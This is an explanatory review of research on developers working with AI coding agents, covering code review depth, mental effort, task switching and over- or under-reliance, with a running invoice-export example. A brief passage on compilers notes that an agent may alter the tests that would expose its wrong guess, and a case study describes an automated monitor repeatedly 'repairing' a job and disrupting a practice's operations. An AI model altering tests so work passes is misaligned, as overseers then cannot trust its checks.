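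There is only weak evidence that agents make individual reviewers careless, but fairly strong evidence that review becomes less thorough as the volume of code grows. These records don't show what a developer reads in her own editor before she proposes a change, where much of the review that keeps her in control of the code takes place. Volume probably has the same effect there. If the developer with the invoice page starts producing five features a week instead of two, she will read each one less closely unless she sets aside more time or chooses what to read.

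### Keeping control without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person with no software training who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She could not have edited the code by hand or usefully read it, so she kept control at other points in the process.

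She approved or revised the approach before an agent started. The change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation. After that she tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the agents could not touch live patient data. They could suggest lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones went into the project's permanent instructions.

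This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The trouble came from things she could learn about only through other software. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned results, so missing checks weren't counted. In the worst incident, a monitor treated a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly "repaired" it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

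Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these failures to ask about any automatic check. Does it observe the outcome itself or a convenient stand-in? Is there evidence that it ran? Would a missing result be visible? Could a wrong result set off something harmful before a person intervenes? The operator also tested her checks by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the right one failed. A developer can do the same in a minute or two by removing the permission check from the export and running the tests. If they still pass, they don't cover the permission check.

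The case shows where a person can still exercise judgement without reading code, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure or that the controls reduced defects. It concerns one operator, who helped design and describe the controls, and she still depended on the agents for every repair. Trained programmers can become dependent too. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding less, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program unaided.

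### The case for leaving code unread

Developers who vibe code deliberately give up this understanding, which is reasonable for some work. Twelve of Huang and colleagues' respondents called prototypes and small projects suitable for agents, and none called them unsuitable. One said that a prototype of around 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently." An interviewee who spends much of their time building demonstrations was happy to let the agent "run wild". If a program will exist for only a week, nobody will have to maintain it, so nobody will later need the understanding that review builds.

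Reading may also add little for code that will last, if its behaviour is easy to test in full. If a script renames 300 image files, a developer with a copy of the originals can check the result by looking at the folder. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees went further and argued that if people review the tests thoroughly and the tests capture everything the customer wants, they can leave the code unread and have the AI regenerate it whenever the requirements change.

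As a precedent, Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. When FORTRAN, an early programming language, automated the job in the 1950s, checking each instruction became less practical, and over the following decades engineers developed test suites and proofs instead. Almost nobody now feels obliged to read a compiler's output. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A compiler translates a precise text, while an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may alter the tests that would expose a wrong guess.

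Practitioners also argue that reading selectively is better than trying to read everything. Agarwal and colleagues, who based their theory on a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads, report the view that reviewers find more in a few hours with the right checklist than in weeks of general review. Teams that require human approval only for important changes may also release routine ones sooner. The theory describes what people believe, and nobody has tested it yet, but the company data make it hard to dispute that reviewers have limited attention.

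The best reason to read every line is to know how the code works, more than to catch bugs. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees, who works on a large shared system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues in meetings make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works, and passing tests don't provide that knowledge. Practitioners in Agarwal's sample add that careful reading teaches people to review, so a team that stops doing it may later have no one who can review code. The eight respondents to Huang and colleagues who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work all thought it unsuitable for agents. The sealed-box argument holds for such code only if tests anticipate every serious failure, and few teams have tests that do.

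### Matching the depth of review to the change

How closely a developer should read the code depends on how much damage a fault would do, whether anyone could undo that damage, and how well she knows the subject. Suppose d is the chance that the code contains a fault that a quick try-out won't show, k is the chance that she would recognise it while reading, and C is the number of minutes that would be lost if she missed it. Reading then saves about d × k × C minutes, and it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. Irreversible damage makes C larger, and unfamiliarity with the subject makes k smaller.

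For the spreadsheet download, with invented numbers:

| Part of the feature | Hidden fault (d) | Spotted by reading (k) | Cost if it escapes (C) | Worth of reading | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button and label | 5% | 90% | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Which invoices to include | 20% | 70% | 4 hours | 34 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Spreadsheet format | 30% | 10% | 2 hours | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
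| Permission check | 10% | 70% | 40 hours | 168 minutes | 3 minutes |

A developer can check the button by glancing at it on the page. The permission check is worth reading closely, even if the benefit is only a tenth of what she estimates, because a mistake could show one customer another's invoices, and that can't be undone.

The spreadsheet format is the most likely to have a fault, but reading it is worth less than the time it takes, because she wouldn't recognise most mistakes. Testing it is better. If she spends 5 minutes opening a file with awkward rows, and this reveals 80% of the faults, the test is worth 29 minutes. She may have to ask a colleague or a model which rows are awkward.

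Besides catching faults, reading the format code now could save her 10 minutes of learning it later if she will maintain the page for two years. Reading is then worth about 14 minutes, so she should do it after all. If the page is a demonstration that she will throw away, reading the code isn't worth the time.

The numbers are guesses, and k is the least trustworthy, since people tend to misjudge their own work with AI. A workable procedure therefore starts with consequences, which are usually easier to judge:

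1. Before the agent starts, she picks out the parts where a fault would be expensive or permanent, here the choice of invoices and the permission check. She settles both in the plan, including whether cancelled invoices belong in the file.
2. She asks for those parts separately, so that they arrive in a short diff instead of among 300 lines of button and formatting code. If describing the permission check takes as long as writing it, she writes it herself.
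3. During the run, she reads any request to delete data, use passwords or touch the live system, however routine the rest of the task is. Where she can, she gives the agent only a copy of the data, so that a careless approval does little harm.
4. She reads the parts she knows and tests the parts she doesn't. For the permission check she does both, by reading it and then trying to download another customer's invoices. If nobody on the team understands a part whose failure would be serious, she finds someone who does before releasing it.
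5. She saves the accepted version before prompting again, then gives each new change the depth that its part requires. A second prompt about date formats needs a new test file. If its diff also touches the permission check, she reads that check again.
6. Before accepting the feature, she tries to say where she would add a column or change the date format by hand. If she can't, she reads further, or accepts that she will probably need a model for later changes to that file.

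## What deciding and supervising cost in mental effort

The break-even rule and the review calculation both measure time, but one way of working can be more tiring than another that takes just as long. Working with an agent takes three kinds of mental effort. Choosing means deciding whether to prompt or edit by hand, before a task and again when output arrives. Supervising means stating the request, following the run and checking the result. Switching means leaving one piece of work for another while an agent runs, then returning and finding one's place. Most of the evidence is about supervising.

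### A lighter load with harder moments

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both this and a lighter workload. Developers most often gave these ratings to reviewing and understanding code that wasn't their own (59%), keeping track of changes across several files, sessions or agents (58%), and coping with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

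Both sets of answers can be true, because workload depends on how long an activity lasts as well as how hard it is. If the developer writes the spreadsheet export by hand, she works for 40 minutes with fairly steady effort. If she delegates it, the 7 minutes of review may be harder than any 7 of those 40, but the whole job may tire her less. This doesn't carry over to a day of reviewing one delegated feature after another, because the easy stretches between the hard ones disappear. One respondent said the move from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week."

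Wu and colleagues report no matching ratings for work by hand, so readers can't tell from their figures whether reviewing an agent's code is harder than, for example, debugging one's own. The workload answers also depend on people's estimates of the effort the work would have taken without an agent, and METR's developers were badly wrong when they made the same comparison for time.

In the survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to agree that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work (correlation 0.34) and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). Both correlations are moderate, and the first accounts for only about 11% of the variation. About a quarter of respondents agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction.

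These correlations don't show that tiring supervision lowers satisfaction, though it may well do so. A developer who already dislikes the change in her job may find the same review more tiring than a colleague does. A pressing deadline may also cause both, by making her run several agents at once and feel that she is falling behind. One respondent wrote of being "very pressured to use" AI that added more work than it removed. Wu and colleagues questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether the fatigue or the dissatisfaction came first. They can mostly rule out the simpler explanation that some people tick high numbers on every question, because such people would also have rated their enjoyment highly, and the demands of supervision had almost no correlation with enjoyment.

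Developers who approve code they don't fully understand tended to find monitoring and interruptions more demanding, though the correlations were weaker (0.24 and 0.22). It is similarly unclear whether being overloaded leads people to approve such code or whether not understanding the code makes it more tiring to monitor.

### Time spent checking

*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) measured the work of checking AI-written code before agents became common, when Copilot offered only inline suggestions. In the study, 21 programmers at a large company worked on short tasks with Copilot, then immediately watched their screen recordings and labelled what they had been doing. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new functionality took 14%, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. Activities that existed only because of Copilot, including writing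 prompts and editing suggestions, took about half of the time in total.

The study had no session without Copilot for comparison, and 11 of the 21 programmers had never used it before. The estimate is also a poor guide to agents, which return far more code at a time. The finding that skipping the check often only postponed the work probably still holds. Programmers went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they accepted before thinking them through, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

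In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with 76 people, most recruited from university courses. The participants had 25 minutes for a Python or Java task. They then divided their recordings into intervals and labelled each one with what they had intended, what they did, which tool they used and how they felt. A recording alone doesn't show whether someone scrolling through a file is trying to understand it or looking for a mistake.

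Compared with the 14 people who worked without AI, the 62 who used it labelled more of their intervals as evaluating suggestions (by about 7 percentage points) and running code (about 10), and fewer as reading to understand (about 15). In one recurring sequence, the AI users moved from understanding the task to implementing it, and planned the design only afterwards. In the invoice example, that would mean deciding which invoices belong in the file after the agent had written code that picked some.

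People with AI reported more positive emotions, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and less frustration. Both groups rated mental demand about the same (3.9 with AI, 3.6 without). However, the researchers had put people who rarely or never used AI in the group without it, so the groups differed from the start. Nobody in that group solved the whole task correctly, compared with 10 of the 62 with AI, and failure alone could explain much of the frustration. In interviews, some people who had used AI were less positive. One felt guilty about finishing without learning anything, and another spent three minutes checking a laptop for faults because the AI's code didn't work.

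### Measuring effort during the work

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical brain activity at the scalp while 11 students programmed with AI. Each student did two 20-minute sessions, one with Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, and one with an agent in Cursor, which edited the files itself. They worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application in the other.

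The researchers divided each session into cycles that ran from one prompt to the next. Students read code in 29% of cycles with the agent and 73% with chat when working on their own projects, and in 34% and 62% when working on the unfamiliar application. Students with the agent more often checked the result by using the running program, in 83% of cycles against 47% with chat.

Part of this gap comes from the tools, because people who apply changes themselves have to open the code to do it. The 29% and the 73% also come from separate groups of five and six students, since nobody used both tools on their own project. But the gap was also large when the researchers compared each student's two sessions, so it probably doesn't just reflect who was in which group.

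Schutz and colleagues estimated cognitive load by dividing the strength of a slower brain rhythm at the front of the head by that of a faster one further back. This ratio tends to rise as people hold more in mind. On the students' own projects, its median was about 2.6 times the resting level with the agent and 2.0 times with chat. On the unfamiliar application, it was about 1.6 times with the agent and 1.3 with chat. The difference between the tools was largest while students wrote prompts and while they looked at the running program. On their own projects, 79% of prompts to the agent added constraints or other specifications, compared with 39% for chat. This fits Tankelevitch and colleagues' argument that stating what one wants is demanding in itself.

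This evidence is thin, though, because only three students provided usable EEG recordings for the agent on their own project, and the researchers describe the brain measures without testing them statistically. They also infer from another EEG signal that students using the agent became indifferent to the outcome, which is a lot to conclude from so few people. Since everyone used AI in both sessions, the experiment can't show whether either tool is more tiring than working by hand.

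Two other experiments included work without AI, and their results conflict. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 students did one programming task with ChatGPT and another without it. A similar EEG ratio was lower with AI, which suggests less effort. The effect was small, with AI use and task order together explaining about 2% of the variation. It was clear in the first task but not in the second, where students using AI blinked more, another possible sign of lower load. Heart rate and skin measurements showed no difference.

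In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short Java programs, with or without Gemini to consult. A small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when the main task takes up more of their attention. Responses were 11.2% slower when AI was available, and still 6.9% slower during a quiz on the code afterwards, which the students took without AI. The students rated their workload no differently with or without AI, and their quiz scores were the same, although many scores were too close to the maximum to show much.

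The two results may differ because the students had different tasks. Burelli's students had to produce code, and ChatGPT could do some of that for them. White's students only had to understand code, so the AI gave them a second text to read and compare with the first. If this explanation is right, an agent should save effort on writing and add effort when the developer has to understand the result, and the balance will depend on how closely she reads. But the experiments used different measures, and students in both used chat assistants. Neither experiment compared an agent with editing by hand.

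### Switching while the agent runs

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed logs from 800 developers' JetBrains editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of the developers had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half had never used it. In a separate survey, 62 developers described how AI had changed their work. The table shows the average change in each monthly count from one month to the next.

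| What the logs counted | AI users | Non-users | What the surveyed developers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% said they had become more productive |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edited their code more often, 50% saw no change |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switched context more, 21% less, 53% saw no change |

After two years, an AI user typed roughly 14,000 more characters a month than at the start and deleted or undid about 2,400 more times. JetBrains' *Understanding AI’s Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), a blog post about the research, describes these changes as "largely invisible to the developers themselves." That goes too far. The surveyed developers were not the ones in the logs, so nobody knows what the logged developers noticed, and nearly half of those surveyed said they edited more.

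The window counts are weak evidence about switching between tasks. The growth among AI users was about seven extra returns per working day after two years, and some of those may have followed a glance at the running program. The non-users may have used other companies' assistants. The logs also end before agents, which bring longer waits, were common.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan for a wait that might last "within five seconds, or like an hour." Someone who leaves also has to keep track of both the agent and the other activity, because the agent may finish, get stuck or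 ask a question at any moment.

In a later experiment, 16 people made videos or small web tools with agents. When they used the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and they spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs. Suppose the developer starts another job during a wait like that, and needs 40 seconds to find her place there and another 40 to get back into the export. (The 40-second figures are invented.) She ends up four seconds behind where she would have been if she had simply waited. If the agent ran for ten minutes, the same switch would leave her more than eight minutes of useful time.

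Many developers fill the wait for one agent by starting others. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who had plenty of experience running several agents at once. The interviewees estimated that 45% of their coding involved parallel sessions and only 6% involved no AI. They typically ran three sessions at a time, and usually started another because they were waiting for the first. This uses up the idle time, but every new session adds another set of changes to remember. The interviewees failed to notice agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. One who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine."

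Doing something else while the agent works therefore saves less than the break-even rule suggests, because the rule counts only the waiting time a developer can't use and leaves out the effort of switching. Monitoring agents while doing other tasks was also one of the demands that Wu and colleagues linked with lower satisfaction, although the link may not be causal.

### Whether anyone has measured the cost of choosing

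None of these studies separately measures the effort of deciding between prompting and editing by hand. Schutz and colleagues and Burelli and colleagues told people which tool to use in each session, which removed most of the choice. White's students could decide when to consult the AI, but their slower responses could have come from deciding, reading the replies or comparing them with the code. When METR's developers were allowed to use AI, they also had to decide whether to use it, so the measured slowdown includes any time they spent deciding along with the effects of everything else that changed.

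Choosing between prompting and editing by hand probably takes some mental effort, because choosing well requires a developer to judge both herself and the model. But the effort could be very small for people who choose by habit. A developer who always prompts spends no effort on choosing, even when she should.

Researchers could test this by giving a group of developers the same practice application and a list of small changes, some quicker by hand and some quicker with an agent. Each developer would be told to make a third of the changes by hand, prompt for another third, and choose either method for the rest. The changes in each third would be picked at random for each person. The researchers would record the time taken and the quality of the result, and could measure effort with White's buzzer.

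Comparing the averages would not show how long choosing takes. Suppose the changes take 12 minutes on average when the researchers require hand editing, 10 when they require prompting, and 9.5 when people choose. If the methods people chose take only 9 minutes on the same changes when the researchers assign them, then choosing took half a minute, but the good choices saved a full minute compared with always prompting.

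Even that figure would probably be too low, because people tend to choose the method that suits them, and random assignment removes that advantage. The researchers could correct for this by asking each developer some weeks earlier how she would handle each kind of change. During the experiment, they would tell her to follow her earlier answer on some changes and let her decide afresh on others. She would mostly use the same methods either way, so the remaining difference would come from having to decide.

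A half-minute difference is hard to detect in total times because they vary so much. If the difference in total time between two matched changes typically varies by about five minutes, the researchers would need about 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the half-minute. The time between reading a task and starting work varies much less. If the difference in that time varies by 45 seconds, about 20 pairs would be enough. Measuring only this delay would miss the hesitation that comes later, when the agent returns something partly right. To measure that hesitation, the researchers could tell some people to send exactly one more prompt and then take over, and let the others decide for themselves.

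Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer can estimate how long a choice is worth thinking about. Choosing correctly can't save more time than the difference between the two methods. The button label takes 2 minutes by hand and at least 2.5 by prompting, so she loses time if she thinks about the choice for more than about half a minute. For the export, prompting saves 18 minutes on average at an 80% success rate. If a minute's thought has a one-in-ten chance of switching her to the faster method, it saves 1.8 minutes on average and is worth the effort.

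## Recognising when reliance has gone too far

One wrong choice between prompting and editing by hand usually wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. A habit of choosing wrongly does more harm, and she may not notice because the effects appear later, during some other task. If she relies on the model too much, she finds out when she has to change or repair code she never understood. Relying on it too little breaks nothing, but her work takes longer than it needs to. Several teams published experiments in 2026 on how much understanding people lose by prompting, and some of their results also show what people lose by refusing to prompt.

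### Finding errors in code written with a model

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a crossover experiment, in which each person works under every condition. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers with at least basic Java skills. Each of the three tasks required a single method, a named block of code. One method removed the last line break from a text, one converted a percentage to a grade, and one calculated an invoice from the customer type and order size.

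Each participant wrote one solution alone, wrote another with a chat assistant that used the open model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers tested every solution and sent back those that failed. They then planted errors in the code for all three tasks, for example by adding one to a number, reversing a condition or changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them without outside help. The participants had not expected this, because the researchers had told them the study was about code quality and efficiency.

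| Code | Planted errors found | Modelled search time per error | Average time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 24 min 41 s |
| Written with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 14 min 31 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | |

The search times are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, task order and each person's experience. The difference between code written alone and code written with the AI model is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), but both differ much more clearly from unseen code. People who had prompted for the code kept more than four-fifths of the search-time advantage of writing it themselves. Memory explains part of the remaining difference. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had prompted for.

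Using the model saved ten minutes of writing but made the later search for errors 30 seconds longer, so it would take about 20 such searches to cancel the saving. The errors that people missed matter more. With four errors in each piece of code, participants missed an average of 0.8 when they had used the model and 0.46 when they had not. The additional missed errors would cancel the time saved if each took more than about 28 minutes to fix. This comparison makes the model look worse than it would in ordinary work, where few later edits put four errors into one short method.

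Larger systems may give a different result. A participant who had forgotten everything could reread the whole method in a couple of minutes. If the permission check on the invoice page depends on code in six files, rereading might take an afternoon, and the understanding gained from writing the code would help far more. Agents also return much more code at a time than the chat assistant in the study did. However, the participants searched soon after writing. After six months a developer may remember little of either version, so having written one herself may help less.

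Participants searched more slowly the more of their final code came straight from the model, and the more of the task description they had copied into their prompts. The effect was strongest among those who did both. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it fits what participants said. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and left the rest to "my future self." The screen recordings show no obvious difference in how much people checked with and without the model, so participants don't seem to have spent the saved time on checking.

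Participants had some idea of how well they understood their code. Each extra point in their self-rated understanding, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 20% less search time per error. But about half gave both versions the same rating. A developer can therefore treat a feeling that she doesn't understand her code as a warning, but she may also lack understanding without noticing.

### Extending code that an agent wrote

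In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

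Students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning. Everyone had only the chatbot for this part.

The agent users finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they did much worse on the questions about their code (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). They did slightly better on the extension, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to the better code they started from. After allowing for the quality of each student's first version, agent users did worse.

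The unadjusted result, which shows no harm, is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether an agent will leave her in a good position for the next feature. The adjusted result comes closer to showing whether she could still work on the code by hand. However, a student who did well on the first task with only a chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than one who did equally well with an agent, and the researchers' short background quiz can only partly correct for that difference.

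Within the agent group, understanding varied with how students reviewed changes. The six who sometimes accepted a change by just sending the next prompt averaged 61.5% on the questions. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%, but they also knew more at the start and still scored below the chatbot group's average. Students who copied the requirements into the prompt averaged 65.4%, while those who described the change in terms of code averaged 74.3%, and the two groups had similar backgrounds. The six who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 63.5%, the lowest of any prompting style. These groups are small and overlap, but the last result is a reason not to assume that asking for an explanation produces understanding.

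Users kept relying on the agent even when they recognised the problem. The agent users rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this habit to be "detrimental in the long run."

### Learning a new tool with an assistant

A developer may take on a task partly to learn something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and had known in advance that they would.

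Participants who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer needs when generated code goes wrong.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen did the research as a fellow, published the group sizes:

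| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then ended up handing over all the code writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
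| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But people chose their own style, so those who asked about concepts may have been more motivated or more capable to begin with. Each row also has only two to seven people, so one unusual person can shift its average a lot.

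The four participants who had the assistant write everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with about 25 for the group without AI, so they made a sensible choice if they only wanted to finish. The four who kept asking it to find and fix errors were slower than people coding by hand and learned the least. Theirs is the clearest case of over-reliance in the experiment, unless they took longer because they were already struggling.

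### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how readily people adopt an AI's wrong answer. They used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to the rest.

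Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles to solve, some with access to an AI. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident, at 77.0 on a scale of 100 against 65.3, and their confidence did not clearly fall when the AI happened to give them more wrong answers. The pattern persisted in a later experiment, in which people were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been right.

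Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer without evaluating it "cognitive surrender". The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have thought of the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, though it understates the effect on people who consulted the AI because it includes puzzles people worked on without it. In the second experiment, people who consulted the AI at least twice and had no time limit solved only 20.4% of the puzzles on which it was wrong.

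Even so, access to an AI that was wrong half the time raised the average score slightly, from 45.8% to about 51%. On these figures, people do better with the AI than without it whenever it is right more than 36% of the time, assuming they follow it just as readily whatever its accuracy. Confidence rose by nearly 12 points while accuracy rose by about 5, which should worry a developer.

Unlike someone solving a puzzle, a developer can run the program, and a current model would rarely fail on puzzles this short. But the dangerous errors in code also match what the reader already expects, as the missing leading zeros might. In *Cognitive Surrender*, a blog post for software engineers, Osmani (2026) writes that a developer who offloads still owns the answer, while one who surrenders feels there is nothing left to check.

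### What developers say about dependence

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, nearly all of whom used AI several times a day. From a list of problems they might have experienced with AI-generated code, 73.7% selected over-dependence on AI tools, 64.2% selected reduced understanding of the code, and the same share selected a decline in skill or problem-solving.

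These figures show how common the worry is, but not how much skill anyone has lost. Respondents chose from options the researchers had written, and some may have been thinking of their colleagues. In the same survey, 64.2% said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts. At least 28% must therefore have reported both a decline in skill and significant help with learning. Both could be true of someone who is learning a new framework while forgetting how to debug without help.

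In interviews with 20 of the respondents, 16 said they had found it hard to work out later why generated code was written the way it was. One had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't looked at every file. Another said "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot" and admitted to sometimes submitting code without adequate review.

Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) mostly thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer brought questions about syntax or choice of library to senior colleagues. Seniors used to learn from those questions what a junior didn't know, so over-reliance may now be harder for others to spot.

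The evidence on whether people lose skills they already had is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews it across several fields. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics point out that only 19 doctors took part and that the patients before and after differed. Calculators generally improved students' mathematics. Among pilots, automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures. The aviation result is probably the closest to reviewing an agent's code, where the main task is finding faults. The review found no causal evidence yet for software.

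### Measuring how much someone offloads

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure reliance from what people do instead of what they say. Software records a developer's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and turns them into a list of steps, such as "send a prompt" or "edit the page layout". A language model then picks out the steps that involved AI and estimates the steps that an average person would have needed to reach the same point without it. The result is a counterfactual workflow, a description of how the work would have gone without the tool. If the real workflow has n steps and the counterfactual one has m, then

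offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose the developer adds the spreadsheet export in 12 steps, three of which involve the agent, and replacing those three by hand would take 15 steps. Without the agent, the task would take 9 + 15 = 24 steps, so her score is (24 − 12)/24 = 0.5, meaning she offloaded half of the steps.

To test the measure, the researchers had 40 freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. People usually rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. The one-hour group averaged 0.451 and the four-hour group 0.308. Neither the share of the code that came from AI nor the developers' own ratings of mental effort reliably distinguished the groups.

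The score has two weaknesses for judging one developer. It compares her with an average developer, so if she knows the page well, she gets too much credit for steps she could have skipped anyway. It also counts every step equally, although deciding which invoices to include takes much more thought than opening a file.

It is harder to tell when a reliance score is too high. Padmakumar and colleagues chose code understanding as the goal and asked each participant ten questions about the finished application. Participants with higher reliance scores tended to understand the code less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The researchers then excluded eleven participants who had both fairly high reliance scores and good understanding. This strengthened the correlation to −0.44, and they used that relationship to set a threshold. But they excluded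 those participants for not fitting the trend, which would make almost any trend look stronger.

Of the 11 exceptions, five said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described a long exchange about the plan. The 11 offloaded as much as people who understood far less, so a high offloading score isn't enough to identify over-reliance.

Even with a better formula, a developer would still have to choose a goal. A reliance score of 0.9 could be ideal for a throwaway demonstration. For code she will maintain, the threshold is the point where she no longer understands the code well enough to repair it. If she wants to finish quickly, she also needs a minimum score, because a very low one may mean that she is wasting time. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on the goal, and they looked only for over-reliance.

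### Relying too little

Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance because it leaves no evidence. A customer may complain about a bug, but nobody complains when a developer spends 40 minutes on a function the model could have written. By the earlier estimate, a developer who does three jobs like the spreadsheet export by hand each week loses 18 minutes on each, or about 40 hours over a working year.

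The Rostock results support accepting a loss of that kind for small tasks. After allowing for differences between tasks and people, Oertel and colleagues found that writing without the model took 91.3% longer. Someone who refused the model for such tasks would spend about ten more minutes on each one to search half a minute faster later and miss fewer errors. The extra time is worth it for a permission check, but rarely for code that removes a line break.

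Shaw and Nave's second experiment shows that how much people lose by avoiding AI depends on how accurate the model is. Of the 485 participants, 170 consulted the AI once or never, and those of them with no time limit solved 51.5% of the puzzles. People who used it more often solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. Avoiding an AI that was wrong half the time therefore didn't lower people's scores, but avoiding one that was always right would have lowered them by more than 28 points. A developer who decided in early 2025 that models couldn't be trusted with her codebase may have been right then, but she may now be worse off for still avoiding them.

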